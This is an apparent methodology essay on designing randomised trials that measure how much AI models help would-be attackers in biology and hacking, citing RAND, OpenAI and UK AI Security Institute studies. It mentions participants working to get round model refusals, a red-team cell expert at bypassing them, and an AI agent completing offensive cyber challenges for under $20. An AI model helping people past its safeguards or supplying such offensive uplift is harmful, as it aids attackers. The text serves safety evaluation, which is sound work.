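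The clause affects safeguards, not the capability thresholds. In biology, a model that gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021 is still "High", even if rivals offer the same help. A trial could help OpenAI judge whether lighter safeguards would raise the overall risk. The control arm would use the rival's model in the form available to attackers, and the AI arm would use OpenAI's model with the proposed lighter safeguards. Both arms would keep their safeguards on, because the trial would test a change in safeguards.

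OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival, which limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but the least careful developer sets that limit. If a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could exceed them with very little effort. The main constraint would then be the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

A comparison made at release also doesn't show how much harm a model could enable later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. Its stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get past its safeguards, and later fine-tuning could make it even less safe. Two models that help novices equally on the day of a trial can differ in how much they help a year later if one responds better to further training.

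They can also differ in cost. Reflection AI says that Beam runs on a quarter to a third of the computing power that many models of its class need. A cheaper model could help more people, even if it helps each of them no more than Kimi K3 does. A trial that gives every participant a working model can't measure this difference in access, so the designer has to estimate separately how many attackers could afford to run each model.

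## Using several arms to match different attackers

A trial with one control arm estimates uplift for one kind of attacker. Safety teams usually worry about several kinds, and the same model can help some attackers much more than others, because a beginner may learn a great deal from an answer that a professional already knows. A designer can cover several attackers by listing what each one has without the new model and building a control arm from each list.

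### From a list of attackers to a set of controls

The designer first identifies the types of attacker to study. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, advises companies to write detailed threat scenarios that specify the attacker and the attack's techniques, stages and likely impact. Most scenarios involve one of four broad types of attacker: a lone novice, a trained individual, a funded group or a state programme.

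The designer then lists what each attacker already has under the same headings: skills, sources of information, helpers, money, time and existing AI models. Each list defines a control arm, and the matching AI arm gets everything on the list plus the new model. The controls in the table include existing models, so comparisons with them measure marginal uplift. To measure total uplift, the designer removes those models from the controls and keeps everything else.

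| Threat actor | Has without the new model | Control arm | Possible stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Web search, public chatbots, a little money, nobody safe to ask | Web search and an existing model | Adults with no training in the field |
| Trained individual | The same, plus a relevant education and access to journals | Web search, a university library and an existing model | Graduate students or working technicians |
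| Funded group | Several people with different skills, a specialist, a year or more | A team with a library, an existing model, a budget and a specialist present throughout | Teams that mix graduates in the field with people who have planned complex operations |
| State programme | Staff specialists, dedicated facilities, secret information, many years | Experienced specialists with their usual tools and colleagues | Current or former government scientists |

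Researchers can give participants a library login, a mentor or more time, but not years of training, so to match trained attackers they have to recruit people who already have that training. A novice working alone and a novice with a mentor differ only in resources, so researchers can recruit one pool of novices and randomly assign them to either condition. A novice and a graduate student differ in skill, so researchers need a separate pool for each, with its own AI arm and control arm.

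Participants will never match real attackers exactly. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that researchers can't recruit real attackers, and that the students and professionals who replace them have different motives and constraints. Cost also limits recruitment, and one interviewee who studied legal work used law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* calls a truly representative sample "probably impossible" and recommends recording each participant's background in as much detail as ethics rules allow. A bonus for finishing the task would bring participants' motivation closer to that of a determined attacker, but the same paper warns against payments large enough to be coercive.

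The state programme is the hardest attacker to represent. Researchers can't supply a government's facilities or secrets, so their control arm would be too weak and the trial would overstate the uplift. For this attacker, a structured judgement by specialists may be less misleading than a trial.

A designer can also leave out any type of attacker whose result would not affect the decision. For example, a company may plan to apply its strongest safeguards as soon as a model gives novices substantial help. If the novice arm has already shown such help, a graduate arm would cost money without changing the decision. The graduate arm becomes useful if the novices show no uplift, because graduates may be able to use answers that novices can't.

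### Early trials that varied the attacker

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise of this kind that RAND ran with the models of summer 2023. Teams of three, called red cells, each planned an attack for one of four fictional attackers: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction with political allies and a private military company. For each attacker, one cell had only the internet, a second had the internet and a model called LLM A, and a third had the internet and a model called LLM B. Cells had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans for viability on a scale from 1 to 9.

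The internet-only cells averaged 3.52, the LLM A cells 3.64 and the LLM B cells 2.96. On average, the cells with AI scored 0.22 points lower than those without (P = 0.64). The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8, so the results are consistent with a modest benefit or a modest handicap from AI. The 12 cells worked up to 2,880 hours in total but produced only 12 scores, because each cell wrote one joint plan.

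The four attackers had different aims and resources on paper, but their control cells could all use the same sources, so the counterfactual did not vary. The cells could use English-language websites, but not printed material or the dark web, and Mouton and colleagues used no classified information. That is a reasonable control for a small cult, but a private military company could also pay for specialists and journals.

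RAND also added three cells with other skills, all working for the same attacker. Two "crimson" cells had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. A "black" cell had extensive experience with language models, including getting around their refusals, but none in biology or operations. The table compares their scores with those of the ordinary cells working for that attacker.

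| Cell | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (mixed skills) | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Crimson (operations) | Not run | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Black (language models) | Not run | Not run | 5.24 |

The scores suggest that the choice of people mattered more than access to AI, as Mouton and colleagues also concluded. The scores can't show whether AI helped the crimson or black cells, because neither type had an internet-only control. Crimson cells might have scored even lower without a model, which would mean the model helped them, or higher, which would mean it hindered them.

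The black cell's score, the highest in the exercise, also needs some caution. The cell worked to a later schedule, and only four experts scored its plan instead of eight, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues credit its biology score mainly to diligent reading of academic papers, not to the model. If so, an internet-only cell of equally good readers, the control the exercise most needed, might have done about as well.

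OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 had a control group for each skill level, because it randomised its 50 experts and 50 students separately. Accuracy and completeness both rose more among the experts than among the students. Completeness, for example, rose by 0.82 points out of 10 for experts and 0.41 for students. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts with only the internet.

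The experts and students used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version, and some spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get round its safeguards. An automated check found a refusal in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The larger gain among experts could therefore come from their training, fewer refusals or chance. For security reasons, OpenAI let only vetted experts at a supervised site use the unrestricted version, but a trial meant to compare skill levels should give every group the same model with the same settings.

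The students in OpenAI's trial were also more educated and experienced than the company had intended, with a median age of 25. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general or to compare them with the experts. With 25 people per arm, an effect had to be very large, about 0.8 standard deviations, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Skill levels in a trial of hacking

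A later RAND trial used more participants and separated novices from people with technical skills. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, commissioned the trial, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of linked challenges. Half could use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and half worked without AI.

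On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody in either arm completed the harder chains, so those comparisons provide little information about uplift. A trial with several skill levels may need a separate task for each, because usually no novice can complete a task hard enough to challenge a professional, with or without AI.

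Random assignment makes the uplift within each skill level a valid causal estimate, but skill level itself is not random. Novices and experts may also differ in age, patience or experience with chatbots. In OpenAI's trial, about half the students used language models every day, while very few of the experts did.

The 13-point gap between the two uplift figures is also much less certain than either figure alone. If the 157 participants were evenly divided between two skill levels and about 30% of each group finished, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −16 to +42 points. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that AI helps novices most, although Aguirre and colleagues note that other studies have found similar patterns.

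The speed results point in the same direction. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was significant. These figures cover only people who finished. If AI allowed some slower novices to finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would raise the AI group's average time and hide part of the benefit.

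AI helped novices most with the first questions in the chain, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. A beginner's course might provide much of the same benefit. Giving one control arm such a course would show how much of the AI's advantage comes from basic teaching that attackers can already get elsewhere.

The researchers' summary of the trial describes the control groups only as having no AI access. A novice with web search and written tutorials is a much stronger control than one with neither, so anyone who wants to use the 18-point figure should first check the full report for what resources the control groups had. Refusals also complicate the AI arm. Half of the people with AI had at least one query refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up attempts.

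RAND soon found that skill mattered much less with newer tools. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands itself, using two Claude models available in April 2026. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour with simple instructions, and the whole set cost less than $20. The people in the trial had used AI as a chatbot and had eight hours.

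Sperisen and colleagues did not run another trial with human participants, so they did not measure uplift. Their result suggests that on these challenges a novice and a technical attacker would now score about the same with AI, because the agent does nearly all the work. The difference in uplift between them would then depend almost entirely on how well each does without AI, which makes the control arms more important than before. The challenges could also no longer distinguish one strong agent from another. Sperisen and colleagues recommend harder tests that include active defenders.

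### Setting limits on who counts

Recruiting for a skill level requires specific eligibility criteria. The Amazon study in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* set both a minimum and a maximum for its non-experts. For the biological scenario, they needed at least one college course in a relevant life science but could not have completed a degree in one. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, over 2,000 registered, and 527 ended up in the study. Designers who want a narrow group need to plan for losses on this scale.

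The study excluded people with no scientific training because they could not act on a model's advice, and people with more training than its participants because they could already plan an attack. The researchers' better reason for excluding experts is that most company thresholds concern people who could not pose a serious threat without AI, and a trial with experts can't test those thresholds. They also argue that including experts would inflate the measured effect by mixing their existing ability with AI's help. This is not a good reason to leave them out, because a randomised control arm of similar experts would remove that ability from the comparison.

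Participants read a one-page profile of the attacker they were to imagine, who was a lone actor with $7,500 in three of the scenarios and a smuggler with $75,000 in the nuclear scenario. The budget limited what a plan could include, but participants in the control condition used a traditional search engine for both attackers. The smuggler might also have paid for advice, so a designer following the table above would add paid advice to that attacker's control.

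### Crossing AI access with expert help

The company may want to know whether the AI could replace a specialist, which would matter to groups that can't recruit one. It may also want to know whether the AI would make a funded group that already has a specialist more dangerous, even if it does little for anyone else. A crossed, or factorial, design can test both. Researchers randomly assign people from one pool to four arms, which get the AI, a mentor, both, or neither.

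The table shows two invented sets of results. All four arms have web search.

| Arm | AI replaces the mentor | AI works only alongside the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Mentor | 30% | 30% |
| AI | 30% | 12% |
| Mentor and AI | 32% | 50% |

In the first set of results, AI adds 20 points for people working alone and 2 points for people with a mentor. In the second set, these effects are reversed. The average effect is 11 points in both cases, so a report that gave only the average would hide whether the model is dangerous when used by a lone novice or by an organised group.

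The interaction is the difference between the AI's effect with a mentor and its effect without one. It is −18 points in the first set and +18 in the second. Interactions are hard to measure because the estimate combines the random error of all four arms. A trial needs about four times as many people to estimate the interaction as precisely as it estimates the average effect of AI. With 75 people in each arm, the margin of error on the interaction would be about 19 points, so the trial would fail to detect an 18-point interaction about half the time.

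*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers choose subgroups in advance, including levels of skill and experience with AI, and calculate whether the trial is large enough to detect interactions. Researchers who can't recruit enough people to detect interactions can still use the crossed design to estimate each effect separately, as long as they don't treat a non-significant interaction as proof that the AI works equally well with and without a mentor.

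The protocol for the mentor arm with AI should also specify whether the mentor can use the model. If only the novice has it, the trial represents someone who consults a chatbot and a specialist separately. If the mentor has it too, the trial represents a group whose specialist also works with AI, and the mentor's advice may improve.

### Using people as their own control

Experts are harder to study in separate arms because they are scarce and differ greatly. Someone three years out of a doctorate and a professor with twenty years in virology both count as experts, and in a small trial, chance could put most of the professors in the same arm. One proposal is to have each expert do two matched tasks, one with only the internet and one with AI as well. Researchers compare each person's two scores, so differences in ability between people largely cancel out.

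The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks. If scores are equally variable in both conditions, this design needs (1 − ρ) / 2 times as many people as a trial with separate arms. With a correlation of 0.6, 20 experts would give the same precision as 100. With no correlation, the design still halves the number of people needed, because each person provides two scores.

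Using fewer participants also exposes fewer people to sensitive information. OpenAI gave this as one of its reasons for stopping at 100 participants. It also assigned each participant tasks about unrelated processes, so that nobody could combine the answers into a working plan. A trial in which every expert does two tasks would need the same precaution.

The main weakness is that task order can affect the scores. People may do better on the second task because they have practised, or worse because they are tired. Researchers can balance this by having half the experts start with AI and half without it. They should also vary which task comes with AI, since two "matched" tasks are rarely equally difficult.

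Balancing the order doesn't remove every problem, because people may remember what the AI taught them. In the table's example, AI adds 20 marks and practice adds 5 marks in the second session.

| Order | First session | Second session | AI score minus unaided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, then AI | 40 | 65 | +25 |
| AI, then unaided, with nothing remembered | 60 | 45 | +15 |
| AI, then unaided, with 10 marks' worth remembered | 60 | 55 | +5 |

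If people remember nothing, the two orders average +20, which is correct. If what they remember is worth 10 marks, the average falls to +15, which understates how much the AI helps. A drug trial can wait for the first drug to leave the body before starting the next one, but researchers can't make an expert forget a useful method.

Less similar tasks would reduce the carry-over but also weaken the correlation that makes the design efficient. Researchers can instead compare only the first sessions, before any carry-over occurs. With 20 experts, that leaves ten per arm, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

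The Amazon study avoided carry-over from AI by having its crossover group always work without the model first. In the example above, that order gives an estimated uplift of +25 instead of +20, because the estimate includes the gain from practice.

The Amazon study also found that, in at least one of its four domains, the model had statistically significant effects in opposite directions on improving an existing plan and starting a new one. A designer should therefore add to each attacker's list how far along their planning already is.

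### Dividing participants among the arms

Every extra control takes people away from the other arms. If one AI arm is compared with several controls, it should be larger than any of them, because each person in it contributes to every comparison. The margin of error for each comparison depends on 1/*a* + 1/*c*, where *a* is the number of people in the AI arm and *c* the number in each control. With *k* controls and a fixed total number of people, this sum is smallest when *a* = *c* × √*k*, which statisticians call the square-root rule.

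Suppose a company has 300 novices and wants to compare a new model with web search, an older model and a mentor. With three controls, the AI arm is √3, or about 1.73, times the size of each control arm. Dividing 300 by 4.73 (3 + 1.73) gives about 63 people for each control and 110 for the AI arm. The table compares this split with other ways of dividing the same 300 people, assuming about 30% succeed in every arm.

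| Design | Each AI arm | Each control | Margin of error per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| One control | 150 | 150 | ±10.4 points |
| Two controls, square-root rule | 124 | 88 | ±12.5 points |
| Three controls, equal arms | 75 | 75 | ±14.7 points |
| Three controls, square-root rule | 110 | 63 | ±14.2 points |
| Three skill levels, each with its own AI arm and control | 50 | 50 | ±18.0 points |

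The rule narrows the margin only from 14.7 to 14.2 points, so a designer who prefers equal arms for simplicity loses little precision. Adding controls reduces precision far more. A trial with one control would detect a true uplift of 15 points about 80% of the time, but the trial with three controls would detect that uplift over any given control only about 55% of the time. Keeping the margin at 10.4 points with three controls would take about 560 people.

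The figures are worse when attackers differ in skill, because each skill level needs its own AI arm. A company that divides 300 recruits equally among novices, graduates and professionals is running three trials of 100 people. Each is about the size of OpenAI's whole 2024 trial, which could detect only very large effects once OpenAI split its participants by skill.

The rule assumes that all participants cost the same and all comparisons matter equally. A mentor arm may cost several times as much per person as a web-search arm. For a fixed budget, the best number of people in a control is inversely proportional to the square root of its cost per person, so a control that costs four times as much per person should have about half as many people. If one comparison will decide whether the company adds safeguards, the control in that comparison should get more people than the rule suggests.

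Sharing an AI arm has a further drawback. If the arm happens to contain unusually able novices, the model will look too helpful against all three controls. The three results would then seem to confirm one another even though they share the same error.

More comparisons also make a striking result more likely to occur by chance. If the researchers apply the usual correction for three comparisons, the margin in the example widens from 14.2 to about 17.3 points. OpenAI noted that in its 2024 trial, the difference in total accuracy would have counted as significant if it had been the only one tested. It also warned that such corrections guard against false alarms, whereas in safety testing a missed danger may be far worse.

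A designer can limit this problem by naming one main comparison before the trial starts and reporting the others as supporting evidence with their full confidence intervals. A safety team that has to rule out a large effect on novices might choose to compare the new model with AI-free web search. If the budget then leaves only 20 people for a mentor arm, the mentor comparison is better left to another trial. Comparing those 20 people with the 110 in the AI arm would give a margin of error of about 22 points, so almost any result would be compatible with both a useless model and a dangerous one.

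## Keeping AI out of the control group's internet

Many of the designs described so far use AI-free web search as a control. A few years ago, researchers could provide it by telling participants not to open a chatbot. Now an ordinary search engine may show an AI model's answer above the links, and some of the linked pages are AI-written, so researchers have to build an AI-free version of the web themselves.

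### AI answers above the search results

In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes from web pages. They usually appear above the other results. Google also offers AI Mode, which replaces the list of links with a chat interface.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found Google's AI Overviews on about 18% of their searches. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tracked about 1,000 American desktop users in January and February 2026 and found them on about 42%. Some of the increase may be due to differences between the two groups. But even at 18%, a person who makes 20 searches has about a 98% chance of seeing at least one overview, if the searches are independent.

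Trial participants probably see more AI overviews than the average person, because they are looking up how to do something. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches, half of them about sport, and found that overviews appeared far more often when the search was a question. The test queries in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) came from research benchmarks, and those in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) concerned baby care and pregnancy. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) describes an audit with about 500 queries in each of two languages.

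| Searches | Share with an AI overview | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US adults' own searches, March 2025 | 18% | Chapekis and colleagues |
| US desktop users' own searches, early 2026 | 42% | Agarwal and Sen |
| Trending searches, spring 2026 | 13.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Trending searches phrased as questions | 64.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Trending searches beginning with "how" | 84.3% | Xu and colleagues |
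| Benchmark queries about shopping | 17.4% | *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* |
| Benchmark requests for a simple explanation | 94.6% | *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* |
| Questions about baby care and pregnancy | 84% | *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* |
| English audit queries | 97.0% | *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* |

The rate also depends on the search engine and the language. In the same audit, the Chinese search engine Baidu showed an AI overview for 82% of Chinese queries but 4% of English ones. A designer can't rely on a published average and should run the trial's own questions through the control group's search engine to see how often AI answers appear.

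Whether a search returns an AI overview also depends on its topic. Google says it withholds overviews on sensitive or dangerous subjects, but it doesn't publish the criteria. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 7.5% of political searches, 26.6% of health searches and 39.9% of science searches. Misuse trials usually set harmless stand-in tasks, so participants may get overviews that an attacker asking about the real thing would not. Leaving overviews on would then make the control group too strong. However, an attacker can get around the policy by splitting a dangerous question into innocent ones.

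Overviews also change what people read. In the March 2025 data, people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview about 1% of the time. Those figures are observational, and searches that produce overviews may need fewer clicks anyway. Agarwal and Sen addressed this problem by randomly assigning some participants a browser extension that removed overviews, then comparing searches for which Google would have shown one. People clicked on 0.61 ordinary results per search with the overview removed and 0.38 with it in place, so overviews reduced clicks by 38%. In updated results, Agarwal (2026) put the reduction at 39.8%.

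Removing overviews did not make people less satisfied with their searches, but satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a novice would finish a difficult task. Overviews could raise the control group's score by pointing novices to material they would have missed. Nearly 30% of the websites cited in the overviews that Xu and colleagues collected were not on the first page of results. Overviews could also mislead novices, since the cited pages did not support 11% of the claims in that sample. The first effect is probably larger, so giving the control group overviews would probably make the model under test look less helpful than it is.

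### AI-written pages among the results

The control group can still read AI-written web pages when AI overviews are blocked. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

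AI detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text, and these false alarms distort the estimate most when AI text is rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI pages and wrongly flags 4% of human ones. If only 1.3% of pages were AI-written, it would flag 5%. To correct for false alarms, Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on pages from before 2022, when there was so little AI text that most flags had to be wrong. They also used texts of known origin to measure how much AI writing the detectors missed. The 95% interval for the 24% estimate, 22.9% to 24.4%, allows for uncertainty about both error rates.

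The estimate covers every page in the snapshot, however old. The share among new pages is almost certainly higher, because most older pages date from before chatbots. Visokay and colleagues cite work by the marketing firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles rose sharply and then levelled off between early 2025 and early 2026. Even if that share stays flat, the overall share can keep rising, because each month's articles are added to an older, mostly human-written stock.

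| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All pages | 24% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .org addresses | 14.6% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| Most linked-to websites | 11.6% |
| Least linked-to websites | 27.5% |

These figures count pages, but a trial participant's exposure to AI text depends on which pages they open. Someone looking up a laboratory technique will often use university or other well-known sites, where AI text is less common, so their exposure is probably below the 32.8% for English pages. Participants who rely on small commercial sites will see more AI text.

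An AI-written page is also a weaker form of contamination than an overview, because it isn't written in response to the participant's question and often repeats what human-written pages already said. For some of the 24%, a person supplied the content and a model improved the wording. If AI-written pages are mostly padding, they may lower the control group's score by making good sources harder to find. Overviews and chat modes are therefore the more urgent problem for most trials.

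### How trials have blocked AI

Trials vary widely in how strictly they keep AI tools out. Hong and colleagues gave participants laptops and phones for the study sessions and used firewalls on both the devices and the network to block all known AI tools, including AI overviews. Zhang and colleagues told controls to use Google's "Web" tab, which lists results without the AI overview. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, disabled Google's AI features in the browser and blocked the main AI sites. Agarwal and Sen's extension, from a study of website traffic, would also work in an uplift trial.

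| Study | Method | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Firewalls on study devices and the network | AI tools missing from the block list |
| Zhang and colleagues | Google's "Web" tab, plus a rule against AI | Overviews when someone forgets the tab, and any chatbot |
| Bergh and Vassar | AI features off in the browser, main AI sites blocked | Smaller AI sites |
| Agarwal and Sen | Browser extension that removes overviews | Chatbots, and overviews in other browsers or on phones |

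The firewalls are the strongest of the four, but a block list covers only the tools its compilers know about. Hong and colleagues also had to block assistants built into permitted sites, such as Reddit Answers. New ones can appear during an eight-week trial, so someone has to keep the list up to date. Hong and colleagues also allowed several search engines, and each one a trial permits has to be checked separately.

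The "Web" tab is free and doesn't restrict the rest of the internet, but participants have to remember to select it for every search. Someone who searches from the browser's address bar may see an AI overview before switching tabs. Researchers can prevent this by setting the study browser to open searches in the "Web" tab by default.

Bergh and Vassar had 59 computer science students work in a laboratory for 30 minutes. Close control is feasible for half an hour but much harder over several weeks. The researchers accepted that search without AI differed from what students normally use, because they wanted a clear contrast with ChatGPT. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on three programming tasks, and students with Google scored 69%. The ChatGPT group had no search engine, so the result doesn't show what a chatbot adds to search.

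When the extension removed an overview, it moved the remaining results up to fill the gap, and participants generally did not realise that anything had changed. Uplift trials can seldom hide whether a participant has a chatbot, but they can hide the removal of AI from the web. A blank space or a "blocked" message reminds control participants that help exists elsewhere. In another arm of the same experiment, the extension sent every search to AI Mode, and many participants installed other extensions to avoid it. People who feel deprived of AI might get round a block in the same way.

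None of these methods removes AI-written pages. Working back from August 2026 at 8.1 points a year gives an estimate that roughly 15% of web pages contained AI text in July 2025, when Hong and colleagues were running their trial. Participants in their internet arm had no AI tools but could still come across AI writing on the web.

Researchers could screen pages with a detector before showing them. The invented detector above would remove 80% of AI pages and 4% of human ones, cutting the AI share of English pages from 32.8% to about 9%. Screening may be much harder in other languages. Binoculars, one of the detectors that Visokay and colleagues tested, caught only 15% of the non-English AI text in their benchmark. Screening with it would lower the AI share of non-English pages only from 17% to about 15%, so Visokay and colleagues used it only for English.

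### Rebuilding an older internet

Company policies that refer to a past year's internet seem to require more than blocking AI tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* discusses Anthropic's phrase "2023-level online resources" and warns that such an internet is hard to simulate. By August 2025, search engines had built-in AI and AI-written content was spreading, so AI could influence control participants even if they followed the rules. The paper suggests restricting which search engines or websites the control group can use, or finding another workaround.

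The cutoff year is only approximate. Estimates by Visokay and colleagues imply that about 2% of pages contained AI text in February 2023, and about 6% by the end of that year if growth followed the average rate. Part of the 2% may be leftover detector error. For AI writing alone, a snapshot from early 2023 is therefore almost as clean as one from 2021.

Date-limited search is the simplest way to go further back. Participants use an ordinary search engine that returns only pages dated before a cut-off, say the end of 2021. This keeps out most AI-written pages without a detector. It still lets through pages whose owners later rewrote them with AI but kept the original date, and pages the search engine has misdated. Participants can also follow links from old pages to new ones unless the researchers block them. The date filter may not switch off the search engine's AI overview, so the trial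 still needs to block that separately.

The results also differ from what a searcher would have seen in 2021, because the ranking is today's and pages that have vanished since then are missing. Participants cannot see anything people have written since, including better explanations and corrected protocols.

Archived copies of the web solve the problem of rewritten pages, because each copy is fixed on the day of the crawl. Common Crawl has published snapshots since 2008, and those that Visokay and colleagues used contained an average of 2.7 billion captured pages. A snapshot from 2021 would exclude later edits and AI writing. But it comes without a search engine, so the researchers would have to build one, perhaps for only the relevant part of the archive. If this engine is worse than Google, the control group will find less than a real person would have found in 2021, and the uplift will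 look too large. A pilot in which people use both engines on the same questions would show how serious this problem is.

The other weakness is coverage. Common Crawl doesn't capture the whole web, and it typically holds between 9 and 28 pages from each site with few incoming links. It also preserves text but not video, and participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube the most helpful resource. An archived web without video could be a much weaker control than the real 2021 internet. Researchers could add a selection of older videos, but they would then be choosing part of what the control group learns from.

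Researchers can assemble a fixed collection of papers, textbooks, web pages and videos, check each item, and give participants nothing else. This offers the strongest protection against AI in search and AI-written pages. It also gives every participant the same material for the whole trial, which a live search engine or a changing block list cannot do.

Giving participants a fixed set of sources means they no longer have to find the information themselves, which tends to shrink the measured uplift. This probably happened when Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key paper on one task. Leaving an obvious source out of the set would increase the measured uplift.

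A designer can limit this bias by letting pilot participants search a filtered version of the web and saving every page they open, useful or not. The saved pages, with AI-written ones removed, become the collection. Participants in the main trial then have to sort good sources from bad, as they would online. But they can find only pages that a pilot participant opened, so a small pilot makes the control too weak.

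With any of these three methods, both arms should have the same web, so that they differ only in access to the model. The researchers then need to switch off the model's own web search, or the treatment arm will have access to the current internet through it. Without search, the model is less useful than it would be to an attacker, so the trial will understate uplift to that extent. If the researchers leave search on, the trial will measure the combined effect of the model and the newer web.

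Because of these drawbacks, a live web with AI tools blocked is the best choice for most trials that need an AI-free control. An archive or a fixed collection is worth the extra work when a policy specifies a past year and the result is likely to fall close to the policy's threshold, or when AI-written pages are especially common in the subject being tested.

### Choosing between a cleaned and a current internet

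An experiment estimates total uplift if AI is removed from the control group's internet, and marginal uplift if the control group uses the internet as it is, chatbots included. The second design differs from giving every control participant a specified older model because participants choose which AI to use and how much.

Researchers sometimes ban chatbots but leave AI search features on. This control condition represents a person who accepts AI help only when it appears unasked. Few attackers are like that, since anyone who sees an AI overview can also open AI Mode or a free chatbot. The amount of AI help the control group gets also changes whenever Google changes how often overviews appear, even if the protocol stays the same. Designers who ban chatbots should therefore block overviews too, and those who want present-day conditions should allow both.

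An invented trial with four arms shows what each comparison measures.

| Arm | Succeeds |
|---|---|
| Cleaned internet | 10% |
| Current internet, with public chatbots | 22% |
| Cleaned internet plus the new model | 30% |
| Current internet plus the new model | 33% |

The model's total uplift is 3x (30% against 10%), and its uplift over the current internet is 1.5x (33% against 22%). Comparing the last arm with the first gives 3.3x (33% against 10%), but that figure includes help from overviews and other companies' chatbots. This makes it the wrong figure for a company judging its own model, though it is the right one for an official who wants to know what all available AI adds.

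Running both controls makes sense when one trial has to inform both a threshold decision and a release decision, or when a company expects to argue that its model adds little to existing tools. Without the cleaned control, readers can't tell whether the model is harmless or the alternatives are just as dangerous.

Running both controls to try to show that cleaning is unnecessary is harder to justify. A trial would need about 140 people in each control to have an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point gap in the table, and many uplift trials have about 55 per arm. In a trial that small, similar scores would be weak evidence that the two internets are equivalent.

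If the budget allows only one control group, the choice should depend on the decision the experiment will inform. A control group with access to the current internet is cheaper to set up and, as METR's experience with software developers suggests, easier to recruit for. But it is the wrong control for a threshold defined relative to a world without AI models.

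## Measuring contamination and correcting for it

No block on AI tools is perfect, so researchers also have to measure how much AI help their control group received. A few controls may break the rules by using a chatbot at home or on a personal phone, and they may get as much help as the AI arm. Even controls who follow the rules get a little help from AI search summaries and AI-written pages. Researchers can detect rule-breaking and, under some assumptions, correct for it, but they need an extra arm to measure this background exposure.

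### Detecting rule-breaking

The most direct way to measure contamination is to monitor what participants do. Hong and colleagues recorded application use and screen time throughout their trial, and Zhang and colleagues logged every call to the AI models on their platform. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking AI use in both arms during a trial and setting limits in advance for when to pause it.

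Logs cover only the devices or platforms the researchers control. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that participants had used AI elsewhere. They thought this unlikely, because most participants in the written tasks were on-site staff who were paid by the hour and got no reward for good answers. That argument doesn't apply to the 47 programmers who did the coding and long-form tasks.

An exit survey can ask about every device, including those at home. Hong and colleagues asked whether participants had used an AI tool at any time during the study. Of the 76 people in the internet arm, 65 said never, two said once, two said occasionally (in up to a quarter of sessions), and seven gave no answer. Four people, or 5%, reported using AI. Excluding them changed none of the trial's conclusions. If the seven who didn't answer had all used it too, the share would be 14%.

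People may not admit to breaking a rule, so the true figure could be higher than the survey figure. The temptation to use AI probably also grew during the trial, as people in the internet arm became more convinced between the second and eighth weeks that AI would have helped them. Some of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. Participants are more likely to believe that promise if they have already been paid.

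Looking for signs of AI in participants' work is less reliable. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that partial help from a language model is hard to detect from the output alone, especially when people use it sparingly. In a laboratory trial, the output may be a dish of cells, which doesn't show where a participant got advice.

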